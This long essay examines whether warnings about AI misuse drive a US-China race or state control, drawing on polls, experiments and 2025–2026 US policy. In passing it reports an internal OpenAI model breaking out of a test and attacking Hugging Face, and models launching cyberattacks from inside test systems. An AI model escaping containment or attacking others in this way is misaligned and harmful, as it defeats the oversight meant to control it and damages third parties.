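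Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty labels, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often pairs of labels occurred together.

In the collection, "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", while "regulation" appeared with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" only once. So writers tended to discuss military matters when they had an opponent in mind and rules when they had a catastrophe in mind. Terrorists received little attention, since "terrorism" appeared with "security" only 7 times.

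Two official documents illustrate the difference. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its report. Militarization made up 10.67% of the labels in that report and regulation 3.34%, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Part of this gap exists because the commission's assignment was national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the first Trump administration used more threatening language than Biden's, but had too few documents to tell.

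Most of the scientists' statements in the collection described a danger to humanity as a whole, though Aschenbrenner's essays were an exception. Scientists who warned of catastrophe therefore mostly avoided the language that accompanied military proposals. But a count of 25 selected texts can't show whether any of them persuaded anyone.

### What messages did to public opinion

The best-known experiment on race messages, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, was part of a survey of Americans that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, well before ChatGPT. All the respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. In one, a senior National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that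 the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. The nationalist article had little effect on their answers. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but Hawking's warning about the same danger had no clear effect.

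This result is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that talk of a race creates support for racing. But the comparison group had also just read that a race was under way, so the experiment measured only the additional effect of a nationalist article. Many respondents also saw no conflict between cooperation and more military AI. The correlation between support for the two was −0.05, so people who wanted one were about as likely as anyone else to want the other.

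A more recent Gallup poll found a larger shift. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39% of Americans favoured developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When the question supposed that other countries were developing such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). However, Gallup asked people to assume that the rival's weapons were real, whereas a politician who warns about a rival first has to convince people that the weapons exist.

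Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed behaviour instead of asking for opinions. They had 338 participants play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

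The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each player's general attitude to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rival's recklessness. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice. The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafely, but this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and did not reach it in another (p = 0.113).

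Nobody in this game heard that the other player was wicked, and the setback would have hurt only the player who took the risk, so the result provides little evidence about rhetoric. But players were more careful when their rival was careful, which fits the idea that a race resembles a trust dilemma.

Experiments in the United States and China suggest that reminders of the rivalry between them stir national feeling. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, messages about a threat from China made Democrats and Republicans more supportive of an assertive foreign policy, though that study wasn't about AI. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* found that Chinese internet users became more willing to share personal data with private companies after being reminded of the competition over AI or of American sanctions, and it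 names nationalism as the likely reason. A Chinese AI company could benefit from that willingness without any government action.

Race talk has been least effective with voters when politicians use it to argue against regulation. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and most preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz adds in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most voters in a survey the year before had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Voters cared about the competition but put safety first when they had to choose.

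*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was lowest for the wording about national-security testing of the most capable models. The wordings differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that mentioning national security lowers support, but there is no sign that it raised support either.

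AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* also comes close to testing the message that pessimists worry about. Voters in states with competitive Senate races favoured keeping AI out of the hands of enemies by about 4 to 1, and 81% wanted guardrails on AI, while 6% wanted no regulation. Evidently most people can worry about enemies without concluding that AI companies at home should hurry.

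### Who told the story of a race

Voters don't decide how fast companies build AI, and most of the talk in Washington about an AI race wasn't aimed at them. Many of the people spreading it wanted to sell something or stop a law. Transformer dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

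Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

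Companies and investors also cited competition with China to argue against particular laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though that doesn't show this argument persuaded him. When the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

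*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. The belief is right only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer. Abiri doubts all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country could permanently give up safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears.

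In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri cites misuse as a reason for regulation, and points out that without oversight many more people could get help making biological weapons.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have used the supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks to speed up military adoption of AI. They also argue that AI developers took engineering terms such as "safety case" and weakened their meanings, so that systems can appear to meet standards they would fail.

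They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and supported using the bomb against Japan. During the Cold War, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths per million people each year, with a design target as low as 0.1. He wanted society, rather than engineers, to decide how much risk was acceptable. A bitter arms race was therefore compatible with strict safety standards, at least for civilian power stations.

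The accusation applies better to a company that sells models to the Pentagon than to a pessimist who wants to ban superintelligence. Khlaaf and Myers West say little about that difference, but they identify a real weakness in safety language, because a contractor can use it without adopting the policies that safety advocates wanted.

### How worry about misuse became a policy on China

In one case, people who worried about catastrophe seem to have helped shape a policy of national rivalry. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the restrictions partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling the hardware it needs. AI safety researchers had discussed that idea in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. According to the essay, a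 general concern with preventing misuse turned into a focus on China around 2021 and 2022.

Transformer's account of the people involved suggests the same conclusion. Jason Matheny, who worked on the chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford before joining the White House. RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which both influenced the administration, received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with global catastrophes (and also Transformer's main funder).

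The controls are the clearest example of the process the fear describes, but they also had other causes. The Cairo Review essay gives equal weight to a separate fashion in Washington for finding "choke points" in a rival's technology, which national security officials adopted for their own reasons. The controls also aimed to slow China down rather than speed America up. The essay argues that they damaged the prospects for international safety rules and encouraged China to build its own chip industry. It also notes that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and that by 2025 he firmly supported winning it.

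### Proposals and new names, 2024 and 2025

Nothing had come by December 2026 of the US-China commission's call, in November 2024, for a Manhattan Project-like programme.

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute had already been working with laboratories on tests for whether models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It was still testing advanced models in 2026, and by then the hazards included models that launched cyberattacks from inside its test systems. For these dangers at least, the new name described the institute's existing work more accurately than the old one, although the change had looked like a victory for the language of security.

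American policy changed more. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state regulation and buying more AI, especially for the military. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

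The Action Plan comes closest to bearing out the fear that warnings speed up AI development, but the officials behind it were not taking their lead from people who warn about rogue superintelligence. Several had close ties to technology companies and investors, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Companies wanted to build quickly regardless of the warnings, and talk of rivalry with China gave the government a patriotic reason to let them.

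### The misuse measures of 2026

Within a year the same administration was restricting the release of American models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructed national security agencies to create a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers could then voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The government would get up to 30 days with covered models before anyone else. The order said explicitly that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the benchmark is exactly what a licensing system would need.

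According to Just Security, courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory system because Congress had passed no law to support one. The order therefore stayed formally within ordinary politics, but the administration's next step went outside it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, on which Fable 5 was based, until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a message from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently triggered the decision. It calls the decision arbitrary because officials had done no formal testing and had set no threshold for how dangerous a model could be. The administration's bad relations with Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether the motive was safety.

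An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that export-control law is an awkward fit for what the department did. The Biden administration had planned a category of controlled goods that would have covered the files containing a model, but the Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025. When it wanted to restrict a model a year later, it had to improvise. Securitization theory would predict this kind of emergency action outside the usual rules, though in this case nobody had to persuade the public first.

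Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations at first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but would not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, and in October Lawfare also described the arrangement as licensing in practice.

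In December it emerged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government communications, had gone further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop research on breaking codes and confine any future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories had privately told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models.

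### Leicht's argument that control was coming anyway

In *Locked Down*, Leicht gives rhetoric a small part in explaining these events. Leicht argues that states have always wanted a monopoly on violence and have kept it by taking control of each powerful new technology. On this view, an AI model that can attack critical infrastructure threatens that monopoly, whatever anybody writes about it. Leicht therefore thinks securitization is inevitable and calls this outlook "optimistic fatalism".

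The officials who pushed for restrictions in 2026 were often reacting to particular scares. In one case, an internal OpenAI model had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, got involved because small banks were worried about cybersecurity. He and the banks would have known that hackers are dangerous without warnings from alignment researchers.

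Leicht expects the state to acquire control in small steps, usually without new laws. Officials let a company know that they would like to be consulted, and the company agrees because it fears something worse or worries about its own models. For example, the government stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding software flaws. Once the NSA sees every important model first, it can also delay a release by taking longer over the tests, without formally forbidding it.

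The usual opponents of state control are in a weak position to resist it. Anthropic has mixed feelings about resisting because it takes security very seriously, and the libertarians who would normally defend a company in its position dislike Anthropic. Leicht thinks people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster should work together, since both have reason to distrust a security agency that decides everything in secret.

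To spread power more widely, Leicht wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass even a modest law soon, and independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models. Whistleblowers would need protection too. If the process continues as it has, outside experts who want to discuss a new model's dangers may find that the people they used to talk to now work in secret.

Leicht may be too quick to call all this inevitable, because the government reversed its ban on Anthropic's models in under three weeks and so had not settled on a policy. But the account still weakens the case for keeping quiet about misuse, since the jailbreak report, the attack on Hugging Face and the banks' complaints would have happened even if pessimists had said nothing.

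### Control, secrecy, rivalry and speed

The fear predicts that warnings will increase state control, secrecy, rivalry and speed together. In practice these did not move together, as a rough scoring of the American actions shows:

| Action | State control | Secrecy | Rivalry with China | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a Manhattan Project-like programme, 2024 | No programme followed | No programme followed | Probably higher | No programme followed |
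| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Less regulation, more military buying | Little change | Higher | Faster, if it worked |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Higher | Higher | Unclear | Releases up to 30 days later |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Higher | Officials published no standard | Unclear | Release interrupted for 19 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Higher | Unclear | Unclear | General release later |
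| NSA's request on cryptography, 2026 | Higher | Higher | Partly a response to it | Slower in one field, if laboratories complied |

Every measure against AI misuse in 2026 came with more state control, and most came with more secrecy. People who feared that talk of bad actors would bring in the security agencies were right about the direction of policy, even if the talk was not the main cause.

Those who feared that warnings about misuse would speed up AI development were mostly wrong about these measures. Officials who worried about hackers and thieves delayed models, withdrew them or asked for research to stop. The push for speed came in 2025, from people who talked about Chinese dominance and wanted less regulation. The two messages had different effects because racing is a natural response to a rival who may get ahead, but not to a criminal who may use your product.

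The effect on rivalry is harder to judge. The ban on foreign users applied to Britain as well as China, so it was hardly aimed at one rival. Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. But Transformer reported in 2026 that he was also leading American preparations for possible official talks with China about AI.

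Some measures against a rival also protect everybody. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that requiring American laboratories to guard their models against Chinese theft, for example, would also keep those models from terrorists. They conclude that the effect of security language depends more on which danger a government tries to prevent, and how, than on whether the government speaks for the nation or for humanity.

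### Whether later release means slower development

Delaying a model's release need not slow development. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and the government holds each one back for a month. The public gets each model a month late, but the company still finishes three a year. Its researchers can use each model from the day it is ready, including to help build the next one.

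Delay could slow development indirectly by leaving the company with less income to spend on computing power or by letting it learn less from customers. It could also speed development up for a while, because chips that aren't serving customers can be used for research. Stratfor's warning about American innovation depends on the slowing effect being larger, but Chinese developers had still not caught up by December 2026.

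Holding models back may even help the leader stay ahead. Competitors need access to a model to train their own on its answers, a practice called distillation. If American officials keep the strongest models from the public for longer, Chinese developers will have less to copy. Whether that calms the race depends on whether the leader uses the extra time for safety.

It also brings laboratories closer to the strategy that Simeon Campos feared in 2023, in which a developer races internally and releases little. Campos expected companies to choose this strategy themselves, for fear of misuse. In 2026 the government pushed them to release less but did nothing about the internal racing. For an alignment pessimist, that could be worse than open release at the same pace, because outsiders would have less chance to notice a model misbehaving.

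The NSA's request was the exception because it concerned research itself, but it covered only cryptography. VandeHei could not establish whether every laboratory had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

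## Why some pessimists say little about misuse, and what that costs

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. It would then act on whatever those wishes had in common. One of his reasons was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's initial instructions.

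People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He said he would worry about terrorists once he had finished worrying about well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, because the outcome would be the same and the researchers were far more likely to build an AI first. He also said that worrying about terrorists gives people an excuse to go back to shouting about politics, which they find more satisfying. He objected to this worry as a distraction and did not claim that it would make anybody build AI faster.

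Yudkowsky did discuss misuse. He imagined terrorists skilled enough to control a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so the best they can do is tell him to consult the considered wishes of the whole world, and then take the same advice themselves. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether projects this careful would have anything left to fight over.

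His remedy was to change what the winner gets. If the first superintelligence will serve everyone, it matters less who builds it. But this only works if rivals believe that the programmers gave it the goal they announced, and a hostile government would have little reason to believe them.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was telling people to ignore politics without saying what to do about everyone else who was building AI. The only plan left was for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) to build it first. Even if it succeeded, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they publicised their work. He said this had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Security agencies can notice a powerful technology even if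 its inventors never mention an enemy, and the NSA's 2026 request to OpenAI and Anthropic about cryptography makes Hibbard's objection look stronger now than it may have in 2005.

### Dangerous ideas

Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for deciding what to leave unsaid. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An attention hazard can arise even if the idea is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many options and must work out which are worth trying. Defenders who discuss their worst weaknesses in public help attackers choose, as al-Zawahiri's memo about biological weapons suggests.

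Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Thane Ruthenis applied similar reasoning to AI risk as a whole in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022). An "exfohazard" is information that leads to bad outcomes if a large part of society knows it. Ruthenis supposes that researchers can give an AI any goal they like. Describing a hell to it takes about as much information as describing a utopia, so anyone who can build one can build the other. With worse methods, the AI gets more or less random goals and kills everyone quickly. Ruthenis thinks even that outcome would be better than letting most governments, companies or voters choose the goal, because he expects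 many of them to choose something monstrous.

Anyone who understands all this also understands that whoever solves alignment could decide the entire future, and may wonder whether the AI could follow their own preferences. Ruthenis wrote that if the powerful know they are racing for more than a weapon, "humanity has already lost". He was happy for politicians and the public to hear that more capable AI leads to bad outcomes, but not to hear a detailed explanation of why. His example was artists' anger at AI companies for copying their work, which could produce restrictions without giving anybody the idea of becoming a god.

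Ruthenis wanted silence about misuse because he thought misuse could be worse than extinction. So a pessimist who says little about misuse may still consider it important.

Ruthenis was less convincing about who should control the AI. He suggested a small group of altruists who knew philosophy well, probably from his own online community, and admitted that this made him feel like a supervillain. One commenter suggested that the feeling might be a moral rule working as intended. Another thought the real task was to prevent anybody from having total control. Ruthenis wasn't sure he should have written the post, and he later argued openly for an international ban, which doesn't require anyone to trust a small group.

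Carlsmith sees a further difficulty in the pessimists' theory. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he compares people who ask "aligned with whom?" to a queen in *Game of Thrones* who stays behind to secure her throne while an army of the dead invades. He asks the question anyway, because one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI seems to apply to people too. Yudkowsky holds that human values are fragile. If a superintelligence had nearly all of them but lacked, say, our dislike of boredom, it might create a worthless future in which one ideal experience repeats forever.

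But people's values also differ, and some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss. If small differences in values ruin the future, each of us should fear almost everyone else's superintelligence nearly as much as a misaligned one. Carlsmith does not believe this, and he expects many people would do far better than a misaligned AI. Anyone who did believe it would have an enmity close to 1 towards every competitor, however decent. Pessimists could therefore encourage a race just by explaining why they expect AI to go wrong, even if they never mention bad actors.

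### What a pessimist can say

The most cautious choice is to leave misuse out. *ASI will likely be misaligned* (2025) includes a dialogue in which a character called Alice finds misuse a compelling reason not to build powerful AI until countries coordinate better, but declines to discuss it. She explains that nations have a sensible reason to want AI first if they see it as a tool that brings dominance and think it impossible to agree that nobody will have it. She prefers to argue that AI companies are not building tools that obey their users.

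Alice at least says what she is leaving out. If a speaker never mentions misuse, listeners may conclude that the speaker thinks it trivial or has never considered it. They will still hear about terrorists and dictators from others, including people who want to sell AI to the Pentagon. And when somebody asks "what about China?", a speaker who has avoided the subject will have no prepared answer.

Pessimists can also discuss misuse without naming a national enemy. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, did this in a 2026 Clearer Thinking interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* Asked for a cynical explanation of why companies want superintelligence, he said that controlling it would bring enormous power, and that this was a separate concern from extinction. He could imagine that power attracting certain people and states but didn't say which, so an American listener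 can apply the concern to the US government as easily as to China's.

Many American listeners will think of Beijing anyway. Bourgon also agreed that superintelligence would probably give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, as Aschenbrenner also thinks. Bourgon had questioned whether it even makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence, but listeners may miss that subtle qualification when the advantage is so large.

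Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the qualification more prominent. He told Rodriguez that one to ten AI minds might end up deciding almost everything, then asked who gets to choose their values. He answered that nobody does yet, because nobody has solved the alignment problem. A listener tempted by the power learns immediately that it isn't available. Even so, it is hard to discuss theft for long without naming the suspected thieves, and Kokotajlo also reports that security experts at the major laboratories think the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them.

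A pessimist can also present misuse as another reason for limits that bind every country. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky told governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests" and to make clear that anyone who talks of arms races is a fool. Misuse fits this message well, since a ban on superintelligence would keep it from everyone, including tyrants, and listeners should infer that their own side can't have it either.

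The pessimists' approach goes wrong if listeners believe in the danger but not in the proposed treaty. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement. A listener who agrees may give up on the proposed limits but still fear the danger. Enforcing the limits can also reintroduce an enemy. Yudkowsky wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from large training runs, and a country that refused to stop its own runs would presumably feel threatened.

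The boldest approach is to lead with misuse because security officials take it seriously. They have money and authority, they deal with adversaries for a living, and they may agree to a meeting about stolen models when they would not agree to one about alignment. But they may then conclude that America needs better AI than its adversary. China may hear these warnings too. Palladium, for example, quotes Sam Altman's warning that if China led in AI, it would force companies to share user data and develop new cyberweapons.

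The risk that a warning fuels a race depends largely on which threat the speaker puts first. Judging by the American measures of 2026, a pessimist can warn officials about criminals and terrorists with a fairly small risk of starting a race, though the warning may lead to more secrecy. A warning about a rival state is safer if it also calls for common limits, because the speaker then proposes a response to the threat before somebody else does.

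### Careless talk about China

Some disputes have been more about wording than about whether to raise the subject. In August 2023 a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described "China" as trying to preserve its access to chips by smuggling them, buying ones just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. An AI safety researcher wrote to complain that no single actor had done all of these things, since companies or smugglers had done some and the government had done others. He thought treating them as one opponent encouraged readers to think in terms of us and them and to overlook agreements that would benefit both sides.

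He also pointed out that Google and Microsoft care much more about each other's supply of chips than about Alibaba's. Describing the competition as America against China hides that rivalry. An essay in *Time* similarly suggests that it may not matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft. It matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved, and talk of an arms race helps them justify pursuing their own interests.

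One respondent shared much of the concern but thought the complaint understated how much governments shape AI through export controls and subsidies. Others said that American companies are American in ways that matter, since they pay taxes in the United States, follow its laws and could provide it with strategic assets in a conflict. Another saw no use in refusing to call AI development a competition, because whoever builds AGI first might be able to crush everyone else.

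The critics were right that governments matter, and governments have become more involved since then. But the original advice still holds. A writer can attribute smuggling to the smuggler and subsidies to the ministry without playing down either, which helps readers see whom an agreement would need to restrain.

### Whether to call people enemies

Pessimists can also stir up hostility between groups in the same country. In a public post early in 2026, Yudkowsky warned Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The post suggests that fear of how officials will react does not always keep him from mentioning power-seekers.

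Andrew Critch, a mathematician who once worked at MIRI, used the post as an example in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026). He argued that telling two groups that they hate each other can help make it true. People who expect to have to destroy a rival are less likely to look for an arrangement that suits both, which makes conflict, and eventually catastrophe, more likely. Without lying, speakers can still choose how often, how forcefully and to whom they say such things. Telling one uninvolved colleague that two leaders hate each other does little harm, but announcing it to one of them in a prominent post may do a lot.

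Several readers objected. One pointed out that hostility can be one-sided, and that a group under attack may be worse off if nobody warns it. On this reading, Yudkowsky was warning the world's politicians about companies that already saw them as obstacles. Critch agreed that such warnings can help, but thought Yudkowsky was encouraging hostility towards both camps.

Another objection was that Critch's advice would make people less truthful. The reader who raised it thought the relationship between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei obviously went beyond ordinary competition. Officials who attend AI summits need to know this, as do researchers whose plans require the labs to cooperate. If people must first consider whether mentioning it would worsen the enmity, those plans may depend on cooperation that will never happen.

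Others thought enmity was justified. One reader argued that someone who insists on building a machine that will probably kill everyone is an enemy. Another wrote that if pessimists can't bring themselves to say so, nobody will believe they are as worried as they claim. Elsewhere, a critic of the AI safety community complained that it had been far too friendly to OpenAI, recommending jobs on safety teams whose research the company would inevitably use to build more capable AI.

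The best reply was that a speaker can condemn people's actions without calling them evil. Researchers who are called evil may stop listening or decide they might as well behave that way, and colleagues who could have changed their minds may give up. Critch also rejected the charge of "tone policing", because he was threatening nobody and proposed only that people say when a remark seems likely to escalate a conflict.

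Hegseth was a risky audience, even if Yudkowsky was right about the companies. A government that distrusts a domestic company can regulate it, which need not lead to a race, but it can also take the company's technology for itself. One reader who roughly agreed with Yudkowsky worried about this, suspecting that members of the administration would want the power and feel sure they could handle it.

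### The price of restraint

If the people who think hardest about advanced AI say little about misuse, governments may prepare less well for it. Pessimists can reply that plenty of other people warn about terrorism, and that limits on AI development protect against it too. This reply is reasonable for bioweapons, which already have the attention of government testers. It is weaker for coups, because officials may be slow to investigate a danger that comes from their own superiors.

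Warning about misuse can be worthwhile even if AI will probably kill everyone, though a pessimist might say that preparing for tyrants is pointless in that case. Suppose, for illustration, that if AI stays under human control, there is a 30% chance that somebody uses it to create a tyranny as bad as extinction, and that public warnings would reduce this to 20%. If control holds, the chance of a good future then rises from 70% to 80%. But the warnings also encourage a race, which makes control less likely to hold. Speaking up is still worthwhile if the race removes less than one-eighth of the chance of control, however small that chance was to begin with.

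Only proportions matter here, as in the earlier example of a pessimist deciding whether to race, so the limit is the same whether the original chance of control was 90% or 5%. If tyranny is only half as bad as extinction, the limit falls to one-eighteenth. Pessimism about alignment therefore justifies silence only if the pessimist also thinks that warnings do a lot to cause a race or little to stop tyrants.

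Saying little about misuse can also lose pessimists allies. Many officials and voters doubt that AI will ever escape human control, but they can easily imagine a dictator or a terrorist misusing it, and might support the same restrictions for that reason. Pessimists reply that such allies are unreliable, because someone who joins out of fear of China may leave once military leaders promise that America will win. Rob Bensinger's reply to Aschenbrenner suggests a way to approach security officials without relying on fear of misuse, which is to present superintelligence as a way for a country to destroy itself. But this won't win over people who don't believe in misalignment.

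Silence also leaves the subject to people who favour a race. If only they talk about what a dictatorship could do with AI, racing may seem to be the only solution. Pessimists can reasonably object that describing a rival's crimes, even to argue against racing, reminds people why they wanted to race. But Aschenbrenner's readers had already heard about the crimes. Many of them lacked an explanation of why building superintelligence first might not protect them, and pessimists can't give one without discussing the rival.

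Finally, people may stop trusting a speaker if they learn that he kept quiet for strategic reasons. Ruthenis's advice to keep quiet was published on a public forum, where any official or journalist could read it. Someone who found it might wonder what else pessimists were leaving out, and Bostrom's warning about suppressed ideas suggests that they would go looking. They could then also come to doubt what pessimists say about misalignment, which pessimists most want people to believe.

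Pessimists can answer that choosing a subject is not lying. Doctors who campaign against smoking don't have to give equal time to alcohol, and MIRI has a stated rule of candour. This defence works for a speaker who says little about misuse but answers honestly when asked, though not for one who calls misuse unlikely or unimportant while privately believing the opposite.

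## Whether strategic speech distorted stated risk rankings

Pessimists who fear a race could mislead people about misuse in three ways. The first is to state a false ranking, for example by calling misuse a minor problem while privately thinking it almost as dangerous as misalignment. The second is selective emphasis, where a speaker says only true things but gives nine talks out of ten on misalignment, leaving the audience to infer that misuse matters much less. The third is motivated belief. Pessimists who think misuse matters a great deal have to choose between warning about it and avoiding a race. They would escape that choice if misuse didn't matter much, and if they keep saying it doesn't, they may come to believe it.

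Private messages or anonymous answers could expose a false ranking, because they would differ from what the speaker says in public. Court cases sometimes reveal such messages, as with Altman's email to Musk. A direct question should resolve selective emphasis, since a speaker who merely left misuse out can then say where it ranks. Motivated belief is much harder to detect because the speaker would give the same answer in public, in private and under oath. The evidence has to come from the history of the belief. It would look suspicious if the belief appeared just when it became useful, or if the speaker accepted weaker arguments for it than for less convenient conclusions.

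### What silence tells a listener

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people who speak publicly about AI rank misuse high among its risks. Of the other 700, 95%, or 665 people, say little about misuse. If nobody has a strategic motive, only 10% of the 300, or 30 people, say little about it. Silence is then strong evidence that a person doesn't rank misuse high, because only 30 of the 695 quiet people, about 4%, rank it high.

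Now suppose that fear of a race keeps 60% of the 300 speakers who ranked misuse high quiet. Those 180 people make up about 21% of the 845 quiet speakers, so silence lowers the listener's estimate that a speaker ranked misuse high only from 30% to 21%. A listener who thinks this motive is equally likely to be present or absent ends up at about 14%.

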